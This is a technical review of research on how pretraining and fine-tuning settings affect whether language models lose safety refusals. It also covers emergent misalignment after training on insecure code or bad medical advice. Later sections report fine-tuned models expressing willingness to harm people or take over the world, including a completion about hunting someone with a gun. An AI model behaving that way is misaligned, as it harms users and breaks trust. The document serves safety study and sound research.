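All the OLMo-1B versions came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later versions had trained on more text and at lower rates. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues pretrained new models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding random noise of the same size to each model's weights worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. With enough noise or a high enough fine-tuning rate, the growing damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more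 pretraining.

### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

Most developers lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because it reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues tested leaving this step out in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 350 and 500 billion tokens. After warmup, they either held the learning rate constant or lowered it on one of three schedules, to a tenth of its peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned each model on general instructions at a range of learning rates and kept the version with the best AlpacaEval score.

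| | 1B, no decay | 1B, best with decay | 8B, no decay | 8B, best with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (held-out text) | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.119 | 1.992 |
| Average score after fine-tuning | 54.4 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| TruthfulQA after fine-tuning | 43.4 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 41.4 |

TruthfulQA, one of the three tests in the average, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It is the closest measure of safety here, since this study did not test refusals.

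A gain of 0.3 points from single pretraining runs is weak evidence on its own, but the models without decay also had the best average in four further comparisons, which used longer pretraining, an extra stage on higher-quality text, or both. The gains there ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 points, though they varied by test. After the extra stage, the 8-billion-parameter model without decay beat every other model on school mathematics by at least 7 points, but it scored 64.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 69.7 for the best model with decay.

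*Experiment 950*, from the open language-model project Marin, suggests the opposite. It compared three 1.4-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens to similar losses. After fine-tuning with the same recipe, the model whose learning rate had stayed high longest averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval over four runs, while the model with the lowest rate averaged 1.10. Both scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale, and each schedule had only one pretraining run.

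According to Marin, a high learning rate leaves a model with larger weights, which need larger updates before its behavior changes. This could reconcile the two results, because Marin used the same fine-tuning rate for all three models, whereas Yano and colleagues searched for the best rate for each. They chose 0.0003 for the 1-billion-weight model without decay and 0.0001 for every model of that size with decay. If they had used 0.0001 for all of them, the ranking might have been different.

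### How decay could make a model fragile

Rofin and colleagues attribute the harm from long pretraining mainly to learning-rate decay, by way of sharpness. A simple case shows how the learning rate can limit sharpness. Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is a weight's distance from the minimum and $h$ is the sharpness. The gradient is $hx$, so a plain gradient step at learning rate $\gamma$ gives

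$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma h)\,x$$

If $h$ exceeds $2/\gamma$, the weight overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below $2/\gamma$. In many networks, sharpness rises during training to this limit and then stays near it, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Cutting the learning rate $\gamma$ to a tenth raises the limit tenfold. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has definitively shown this pattern in language models, which train on small batches with optimizers that rescale the gradient.

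The link from sharpness to forgetting is more direct. Because pretraining ends near a minimum, a change of $\Delta$ in the weights during fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the sharpness in the direction of the change. If $\kappa$ triples, the same change does three times the damage. This approximation comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. In their experiments it usually overestimated the damage, especially after large changes.

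To estimate sharpness in large models, Rofin and colleagues made tiny random changes to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Two of their five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained with a learning rate that stayed constant until near the end and then dropped. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to drop and then rose steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM3 for 500 steps, forgetting rose sharply at the same point. The drop in learning rate may have caused both increases, but developers often switch to higher-quality text at that stage, which could also explain them.

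They also tested this directly by training a version of SmolLM3, already trained for 3.8 million steps, for 2,000 more in two separate runs. One kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the second half. Sharpness did not rise in either run, and if anything it fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short, or that the different pretraining text they used disturbed it. The test added only 0.05 percent to the model's training, so it is weak evidence against the theory. But it is the only experiment in which they changed the decay themselves, and they say they cannot claim causality.

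Watts and colleagues provide better causal evidence from smaller models. They varied the learning rate schedule directly in models with 60 million weights and compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but lowering it over only the last 5 percent, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse, and they reduced sharpness in the direction fine-tuning moved the weights.

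In a larger test, OLMo-2-1B was trained on another 50 billion tokens with a method that penalizes sharpness. Before fine-tuning, it scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for a model with ordinary training. It then lost 31 percent less ability than the other model when fine-tuned on mathematics and 35 percent less when fine-tuned on general instructions, but there was no benefit with music data.

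Learning-rate decay is probably only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues' small models all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were still more fragile. Weight decay may also contribute to Yano and colleagues' result, since it shrinks the weights more when the learning rate stays high. With their settings, weight decay over the last 20,000 steps would reduce an earlier update's direct contribution to 55 percent of its previous size at a constant learning rate, and to 74 percent if the rate fell steadily to zero. Some of the benefit they attribute to the schedule could therefore come from weight decay, which Han and colleagues found beneficial.

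### Whether easily learned safety is easily lost

Models are often fine-tuned again after safety training. A base model that learns refusals easily helps during safety training, but later fine-tuning might remove those refusals just as easily.

According to Marin's account of weight size, higher weight decay gives a model smaller weights, so an update of a given size changes its behavior more, whether the update teaches refusals or removes them. The sharpness account gives more reason for hope, because Watts and colleagues' flatter models could learn more for the same amount of forgetting. However, they measured forgetting of pretraining text. A base model with a flat pretraining loss may still end up, after safety training, at a point where small changes in the weights remove its refusals.

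Han and colleagues looked for a trade-off in general abilities, but not in refusals. Models that learned the reasoning tasks better sometimes lost more of their earlier benchmark accuracy, though they also tended to finish with higher accuracy.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that aligned models generally tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a compressed version of all its training data and derive that further training disturbs its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens 1,000 times as fast. In their experiments, models lost aligned behavior quickly at first, then more slowly as they neared their pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and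 in models with more pretraining data, and more deeply aligned models reverted faster.

This is the closest existing evidence that easily learned safety behavior is also easily lost. But the theory's only variables are the sizes of the datasets, and it assumes that the model learned them all together. It therefore cannot predict the effect of changing a hyperparameter such as weight decay.

Models also do not always revert. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) continued fine-tuning its models on 728 million tokens of ordinary conversations and found that they stayed about as aligned as they were after post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a learned habit of checking responses for safety also survived harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in a model that had learned it only in post-training, but a model that had also practiced it in pretraining kept it longer.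 Whether a behavior lasts evidently depends heavily on the content of the later training, so a test of pretraining settings would have to include both harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

### The experiment that would decide it

Such a test would need four steps.

1. Pretrain the same model on the same text with two values of one setting, such as a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.3, using several seeds for each.
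2. Give every model the same kind of safety training, and stop each at the same harmful-response rate, so that none starts with more safety to lose.
3. Fine-tune all of them on harmless data and, separately, on harmful data, at several learning rates.
4. Compare harmful-response rates at points where the models have learned the new data equally well.

If the models that learned refusals faster also lost them faster, the trade-off would exist for that setting. Otherwise, developers could choose the more adaptable base model without making refusals less durable.

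The compute needed would be manageable at small scale. If the loss of refusals varies between runs about as much as average non-refusal rates did in Chang and colleagues' models, a 5-point difference would equal two standard errors with four pretraining runs per value. Comparing two values would then take eight pretraining runs, or about 6,000 GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as those models did.

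No published experiment appears to have varied a pretraining hyperparameter, safety-trained the resulting models, and then fine-tuned them again. Han and colleagues did much of the first part but did not fine-tune their safety-trained models again. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) has a similar design, but it varied when safety data entered pretraining, not a hyperparameter. Lu and colleagues found that models with nearly equal refusal rates can lose different amounts of refusal in later training because of a small difference in their last pretraining data. The effect of a difference in weight decay or schedule could plausibly stay hidden until later training in the same way.

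### What the developer and the fine-tuner each know

The developer of a base model knows its schedule and weight decay, and may have kept earlier versions for comparison, but does not know what data others will use to fine-tune it. The damage from fine-tuning depends on the direction in which that data moves the weights. The person who fine-tunes the model has the data and can test refusals before and after. If the weights are downloadable, that person can also measure their size and sensitivity to noise, but has no base model trained with different settings for comparison. If refusals disappear, the cause could be the new data, the fine-tuning learning rate or a base model that was fragile from the start.

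An early version of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model did well on standard benchmarks but followed instructions very badly after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning recipe had worked on the OLMo and Llama 3 base models, and the team wondered whether its model was "fundamentally broken". Using a much higher learning rate for fine-tuning and fixing the conversation format solved many of the problems. The team then suspected its own pretraining schedule, which an outside user might not have known about.

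A developer comparing several pretraining settings could detect some of these effects by putting each candidate model through a standard round of safety training and further fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. This would catch a base model that is fragile in general, but not one that fails only on a particular user's data.

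## Fine-tuning settings and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples removes its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that harmless examples can weaken them too. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on the instruction datasets Alpaca or Dolly. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of responses with the worst score.

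| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to between 16 and 64, the harm generally got worse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) later reported the same kind of loss with narrower data. Llama 2 and Mistral models gave more harmful responses after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code, which the paper treats as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

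### How much better settings help

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning. Many researchers had taken the results above to mean that fine-tuning always makes a model somewhat less safe. Kim and Kwak's team fine-tuned Llama models on harmless data and varied the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation. On the Dolly dataset, changing these settings lowered the harmful-response rate from 15.96 to 4.62 percent and left the model about as useful.

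Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking one step, which gives the effect of a large batch on hardware that can't hold one. So the three changes amount to two: a lower learning rate and a larger effective batch.

The percentages correspond exactly to 83 and 24 responses out of 520, which is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The standard errors are 1.6 and 0.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. The drop of 11.3 points is six times that, so the choice of prompts can't explain it.

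Variation between training seeds is a more serious concern if each percentage comes from a single run. The drop would still stand out if seeds varied as much as in Chang and colleagues' models, but it would be only about twice the noise if they varied as much as in the widest case Fraser and colleagues saw. If the researchers also chose the best settings using the same 520 prompts, the 4.62 makes those settings look somewhat better than they are. The effect is probably still real, but its size could easily be 8 points or 14.

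### Better settings or less training

A larger batch and a lower learning rate also make the model train less. Dolly has 14,624 examples once safety-related ones are removed, so an epoch takes 914 steps with a batch of 16 and 114 steps with a batch of 128. The learning rate roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step. Over one epoch, the small-batch run at a constant rate of 0.00005 could therefore move a weight by up to about 0.046, while the large-batch run at 0.00002 could move it by up to about 0.0023, a twentieth as far.

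The gentler run may have learned less even if both models are similarly useful. A chat model is already useful before fine-tuning, so one that barely changed would still pass a general test of usefulness, and might even score higher than one that trained properly. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on MT-bench, a general test scored out of 10. The model scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on Alpaca and 3.36 after training on Dolly.

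A fairer check would compare refusals at equal training loss, or at equal accuracy on a task the original model does badly. Rofin and colleagues measured general ability, not refusals, but their matched-loss results make it plausible that a low learning rate would still preserve more refusals. Which explanation is right matters a lot to a developer who needs the model to learn something new, but it may not matter to one who only wants a model that follows instructions and still refuses.

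### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also proposed keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during fine-tuning:

$$\bar\theta_t=\mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\mu)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, and $\mu$ is a number slightly below 1. The average starts at the original model's weights and lags behind the training weights, which smooths out sudden changes. This averaging reportedly preserved refusals better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

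In the simplest version, where the average doesn't feed back into training, the original model's share of the average after $T$ steps is $\mu^T$. With $\mu=0.99$, that share is 32 percent after 114 steps but only about 0.01 percent after 914. The same value of $\mu$ can therefore protect a short run by mixing in a lot of the original model, but give a long run little protection of this kind.

Developers can get a similar mixture after training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) averages the original and fine-tuned weights once, and reports less loss of safety with task performance preserved. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which merges selected layers, got its best trade-offs on school mathematics when the safety-aligned model contributed 10 to 40 percent. These results suggest that much of the benefit of averaging comes from staying close to the original model.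 Comparing the running average with a one-time merge that has learned the task equally well would test whether the smoother path also helps.

### Where studies of batch size disagree

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat at several learning rates for five epochs on 100 harmless Dolly examples, selected because such examples do unusual damage to refusals. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and leveled off above 0.00005. This agrees with the findings of Kim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, and Guan and colleagues likewise suggest a conservative learning rate as a simple precaution.

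The batch-size results are less consistent. Guan and colleagues tried batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20, even though training with a batch size of 2 took 250 steps, ten times as many as with 20. But when they mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 ordinary ones, smaller batches made the model substantially more harmful, as in the other two studies.

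One possible reason is dilution. If 1 percent of the data is risky, a batch of 100 contains about one risky example, and its gradient is averaged with 99 others. A batch of 5 rarely contains a risky example, but when it does, that example contributes a fifth of the average. Dilution can't occur when all the data is risky, as with the 100 risky examples, and very small batches may damage the model until it can't give a competent harmful answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. In all these comparisons, changing the batch size also changes the number of steps, so none of them isolates the effect of batch size.

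A high learning rate makes refusals easier to lose, but it can also help later training reduce harmful behavior. Guan and colleagues trained on the 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions. The average harmfulness score, on a 1-to-5 scale, ended at 3.39 with a learning rate of 0.000005 and at 2.78 with 0.00002. A model that skipped the first stage scored 1.31. The effect of the learning rate was weaker when the second stage used Dolly again.

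### Epochs, and what counts as harmful

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning for more epochs didn't necessarily make a model more harmful, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level over five epochs in all four combinations of model and dataset they tested.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and science questions, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. Only the smallest model, Llama 1B, became more harmful on average.

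The disagreement may come partly from how the studies scored responses. Fraser and colleagues used a model trained to detect whether a response fulfills the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, which classifies whether the content is harmful. A general warning about a dangerous activity can count as compliance under the first measure and as safe under the second. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. A researcher using only one measure could have concluded that extra epochs improve safety or that they reduce it, depending on the measure.

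The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful for the most accurate version of each fine-tuned model. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text.

| Model | Before | Mathematics | Science with reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
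| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two alarming numbers, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are largely due to a measurement failure. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models began answering the safety prompts that way too. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Apart from Qwen 4B, which started unusually high, most of the remaining changes are below 3 points, small enough for random variation between seeds to matter.

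The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was much less harmful than before on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by accuracy on the intended task and always checking whether the responses are coherent. They varied the LoRA rank and which layers LoRA changed, but not the learning rate or batch size, so their results cannot confirm or refute the 5 percent figure.

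Kim and colleagues measured their main result by keyword matching, which counts a response as harmful unless it contains a typical refusal phrase such as "I cannot". This method misses responses that apologize and then help anyway, and it counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as harmful. Dolly's answers were written by people and sound little like a chatbot's, so aggressive training on them could change how a model phrases its refusals as well as how often it refuses. Some of the fall from 16 to 5 percent could therefore come from gentle settings preserving the usual refusal wording, rather than from the model refusing more often. A model judge would catch many of these cases, though the ARC result suggests that it would make errors of its own. Anyone repeating the comparison should score the same responses both ways and have people read the ones on which the two methods disagree.

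### Settings or data

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 16 percent of responses were harmful after fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset, compared with almost none after fine-tuning on ORCA. Switching datasets made at least as much difference as improving the settings. ORCA consists largely of detailed explanations written by larger language models, so its answers may resemble what a chat model would have written anyway.

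Fraser and colleagues tested the effect of such resemblance. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers, which humans had written for Dolly and an OpenAI model had generated for Alpaca, with answers from the model they were about to fine-tune. Training the model on its own answers did much less damage, with the same fine-tuning procedure and five seeds. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after the first epoch but ended slightly below where it started. Updating the weights at these settings was evidently not the main cause of the damage. But answers from a different language model can still be harmful, since Qi and colleagues found that Alpaca's did more damage than Dolly's.

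In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest differences. They ranked harmless examples by how far each would push a model toward unsafe behavior, then fine-tuned separate models on groups of 1,000. With identical settings, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 71 percent of requests after training on the riskiest group from the Dolly dataset, and to 2.6 percent after training on the least risky group.

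That is a far wider range than 16 to 5 percent, but the comparison is uneven. The groups were built to be as different as possible, and few developers would train only on the worst thousand examples in Dolly. The settings were also aggressive, with ten epochs, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00005. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B instead of using LoRA, at a tenth of that learning rate. The groups then ranged only from 10.7 to 2.6 percent. This result is hard to interpret because the method also changed, but it suggests that risky data is most harmful when the training settings are also aggressive. If so, there is no general answer to whether data or settings matter more.

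### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights within which it keeps refusing. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin by moving the weights $\theta$ along two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ and requiring

$$S(\theta+\alpha\hat d_1+\beta\hat d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}}$$

for all moves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ up to some limit, where $S$ is a measure such as the harmful-response rate. The evidence is that small random changes leave refusals almost intact, while larger ones make them collapse suddenly. Fine-tuning can carry the weights out of this region.

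*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that one large step can take a model out of the region where it stays safe, while many small steps might keep it inside. But a hundred small steps in the same direction can go as far as one large step. Small steps help only if they cancel out, or if they reach the same training loss with less total movement, as Rofin and colleagues found for drift in a model's activations.

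Measuring the basin's width along random directions also doesn't tell a developer which learning rate is safe for a particular dataset. A network's weights can change in billions of directions, and a random one is unlikely to resemble the direction that fine-tuning takes. A model could therefore tolerate large random changes and still lose its refusals after a small change in the wrong direction.

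### Drift toward harmful behavior

Wang and colleagues measured the direction as well as the distance. They first fine-tuned a model on unsafe responses and recorded how its weights changed. This gave them a "danger direction" $\hat V$, scaled to length 1. They then trained the original model on harmless data and tracked how far it had moved along that direction:

$$p(t)=\langle\theta_t-\theta_0,\hat V\rangle$$

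They built a safety direction in the same way, from preference training on safe responses. Across three models and two datasets, movement along the danger directions grew throughout harmless fine-tuning, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or went slightly negative.

Qwen3-8B's safety declined in two phases during fine-tuning on Dolly. At first the model drifted quickly, from 0 to about 6 units, but its safety score (higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed and the score fell below 1. This pattern is consistent with a basin that has a steep edge, though Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly on Alpaca. A developer who checks refusals early in such a run could see little change and wrongly conclude that the settings are safe.

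To test whether the directions affect safety, the researchers moved the original weights along them without any further training. Moving along the danger directions made all three models less safe. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the danger directions may reflect more than a loss of safety. Wang and colleagues created them by supervised fine-tuning, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the harmless runs, but created the safety direction by preference training. Some of the movement shared by the harmless runs and the danger directions could come from learning to answer every prompt directly in the style of a dataset. A useful control would be a third direction, created by supervised fine-tuning on harmless prompts with unrelated answers.

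*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety occupies a separate linear part of a model. It also notes earlier findings that freezing the weights that seem most important for safety does not reliably preserve it.

### Refusals that are overridden but not erased

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trace the loss of refusals to the model's last layers. On their account, the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but these layers no longer produce a refusal in response. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small weight changes. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose elevenfold in part of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for science questions hardly changed.

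Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their own safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and harmful-response rates rose from near zero to as much as 86 percent. Random examples had nearly the same effect as examples selected for how much they conflicted with safety training. Guan and colleagues found that 100 random examples left Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness score practically unchanged. The safety training in Guo and colleagues' models may have been easier to undo than that in Meta's chat model. Neither result is a good guide to how dangerous a small harmless dataset is until someone fine-tunes both sets of models with the same settings.

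The evidence that refusals survive inside the model is stronger. Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers and found that the signal for refusing still rose, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the harmful-response rate without changing the weights, and a few safety examples could restore refusals. These results fit poorly with the idea that fine-tuning simply erases what safety training taught.

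Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA and an optimizer that avoids sharp regions of the loss landscape. Both reduced the early collapse, but they protected less well as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. A setting that keeps refusals intact over 100 examples may therefore fail over 10,000, so developers need to test it on a dataset as large as the one they will use.

Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data is a possible but incomplete safeguard. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 of them into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

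## Training length, learning rate and emergent misalignment

An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, unlike a model that has lost its refusals, which helps with harmful requests. Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. A copy trained on safe answers to the same requests did not give such responses.

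About 20 percent of responses were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected for bringing out interesting behavior, compared with about 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Later studies produced the same effect with other narrow data, including bad medical and financial advice.

### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tests whether emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code so they could subtract the harm that any fine-tuning might do. They trained the open models using LoRA at rank 32 for one epoch of 5,400 examples, or 43 steps with a batch size of 128, and used two seeds for all but one of them.

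Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. A run counted as emergently misaligned if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the one trained on secure code.

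Only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this test with both seeds. Three more met it with one seed, and the other seven never did. This count depends on a sharp cutoff. Llama-3.1-70B had gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 points, and the smaller gap just missed significance (p = 0.051). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored significantly better after insecure code with one seed, but this is probably chance, since there were 23 comparisons.

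The gap tended to be larger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but this trend depends heavily on a few models with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can also become misaligned, as fine-tuning on insecure code did to a 32-billion-parameter model in the LoRA experiments described below.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but less strongly than in the original study. On the original eight questions, 7.5 percent of its responses were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.0 percent for the secure-code model, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the misalignment.

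### Stopping before misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models about every five steps and measured how much of the narrow skill each had learned by then. If $C$ is a model's score for writing secure code on held-out requests, the share of the skill learned is

$$\frac{C_{\text{start}}-C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{start}}-C_{\text{end}}}$$

They then worked backward from the end of training to find the latest version that was not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart. The table covers the seven runs with emergent misalignment.

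| Model and seed | Final gap (points) | Last "safe" step, of 40 | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

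In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill (93 percent on average). The skill was writing insecure code, which few developers want, but it stands in for any narrow skill a developer might train.

"Not significantly less aligned" is a weak definition of safe. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with an alignment gap of 2.29 points (p = 0.010), which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the test was equally noisy earlier in the run, a checkpoint with a gap of 1.7 points would have passed as safe, though that is larger than either final gap for Qwen3-235B. Searching backward from the end also favors late stopping points, because a late checkpoint counts as safe if it passes one test by chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 provides much better evidence, because with both seeds it had learned almost the whole skill by step 8 and its final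 gaps were the largest of any open model.

The right time to stop also depends on the behavior tested. TruthfulQA scores got significantly worse in 13 runs, and in 11 of them stopping early avoided this while keeping 99 percent of the skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the skill. In one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the last safe checkpoint was step 36 by the alignment test but step 3 by the truthfulness test, when the model had learned only 6 percent of the skill.

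### GPT-4o at a lower learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. They tried splitting the data and fine-tuning in stages, but small pieces had no measurable effect and large ones overshot the transition. They then trained the model again at 3 percent of the default learning rate. The alignment gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, the 76.5 percent reduction mentioned earlier, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its task performance.

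The slow run still learned nearly all of the task, which shows that the default learning rate was far higher than the task needed. If OpenAI's optimizer resembles AdamW, the slow run could move each weight at most 3 percent as far as the default run could. This finding is useful for developers who cannot save intermediate versions of a model.

Testing one extra learning rate cannot show why the misalignment fell. The slower run may have learned the skill in a way that causes less misalignment, or it may have ended at a point that the default run passed through early on. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the runs at matched loss, which is impossible without intermediate checkpoints. Two learning rates also cannot show the shape of the relationship. A tenth of the default rate might have worked just as well, or 1 percent of it might have removed the rest of the gap.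 Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that trying several rates would avoid 85 to 95 percent of the misalignment, but they extrapolated this from their open models and did not test it. The remaining gap is about half of what Qwen3-235B showed, which is not negligible.

### The harder case of medical advice

Training on reckless medical advice gave much worse results. All 12 open models became misaligned, including the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that had not become misaligned after training on insecure code. For 11 of the models, a safe version existed only within the first four steps. By then the training loss had gone through an average of 38.6 percent of its eventual fall, and none of the 11 had reached 90 percent. The twelfth model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe version.

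The results for medical advice and code are not directly comparable, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on medical advice by training loss rather than by a test of the skill. Loss often falls fast at first as a model picks up the style and length of the answers, so 38.6 percent of the loss reduction could correspond to more or less than 38.6 percent of the skill. But only versions from the first four of about 40 steps were safe, so a better measure would probably not make early stopping work here.

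They attribute the difference to how close the training data is to the test. Several of the 240 sentences concern harm and human safety, and a model that learns to endanger patients is learning about both. On this view, some of the medical result comes from the test measuring the narrow lesson itself. Truthfulness is further from that lesson and behaved more as it had with code. It declined in 7 of the 12 models, and in 4 of those 7, stopping early avoided the decline while still achieving at least 90 percent of the loss reduction.

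Most developers who worry about emergent misalignment will not know in advance whether their data is more like the medical case or the code case. A dataset with a few hundred careless answers about health could be closer to the medical case, and early stopping would then help only if training ended before the model had learned much.

### Cosine, restarting and cyclic schedules

The path of training could matter as well as its length. Raising the learning rate again partway through might move a model from one solution to another that fits the data equally well but causes less broad harm. Zhang and colleagues looked for such solutions in the financial-advice experiment described earlier. They tried a cosine schedule, a cosine schedule in which the rate periodically jumps back to its peak, and three cyclic schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate. For the cosine schedules, they also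 varied the warmup from 5 to 80 steps in runs of about 300 steps.

None of these gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. In most of the model and dataset combinations tested, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell.

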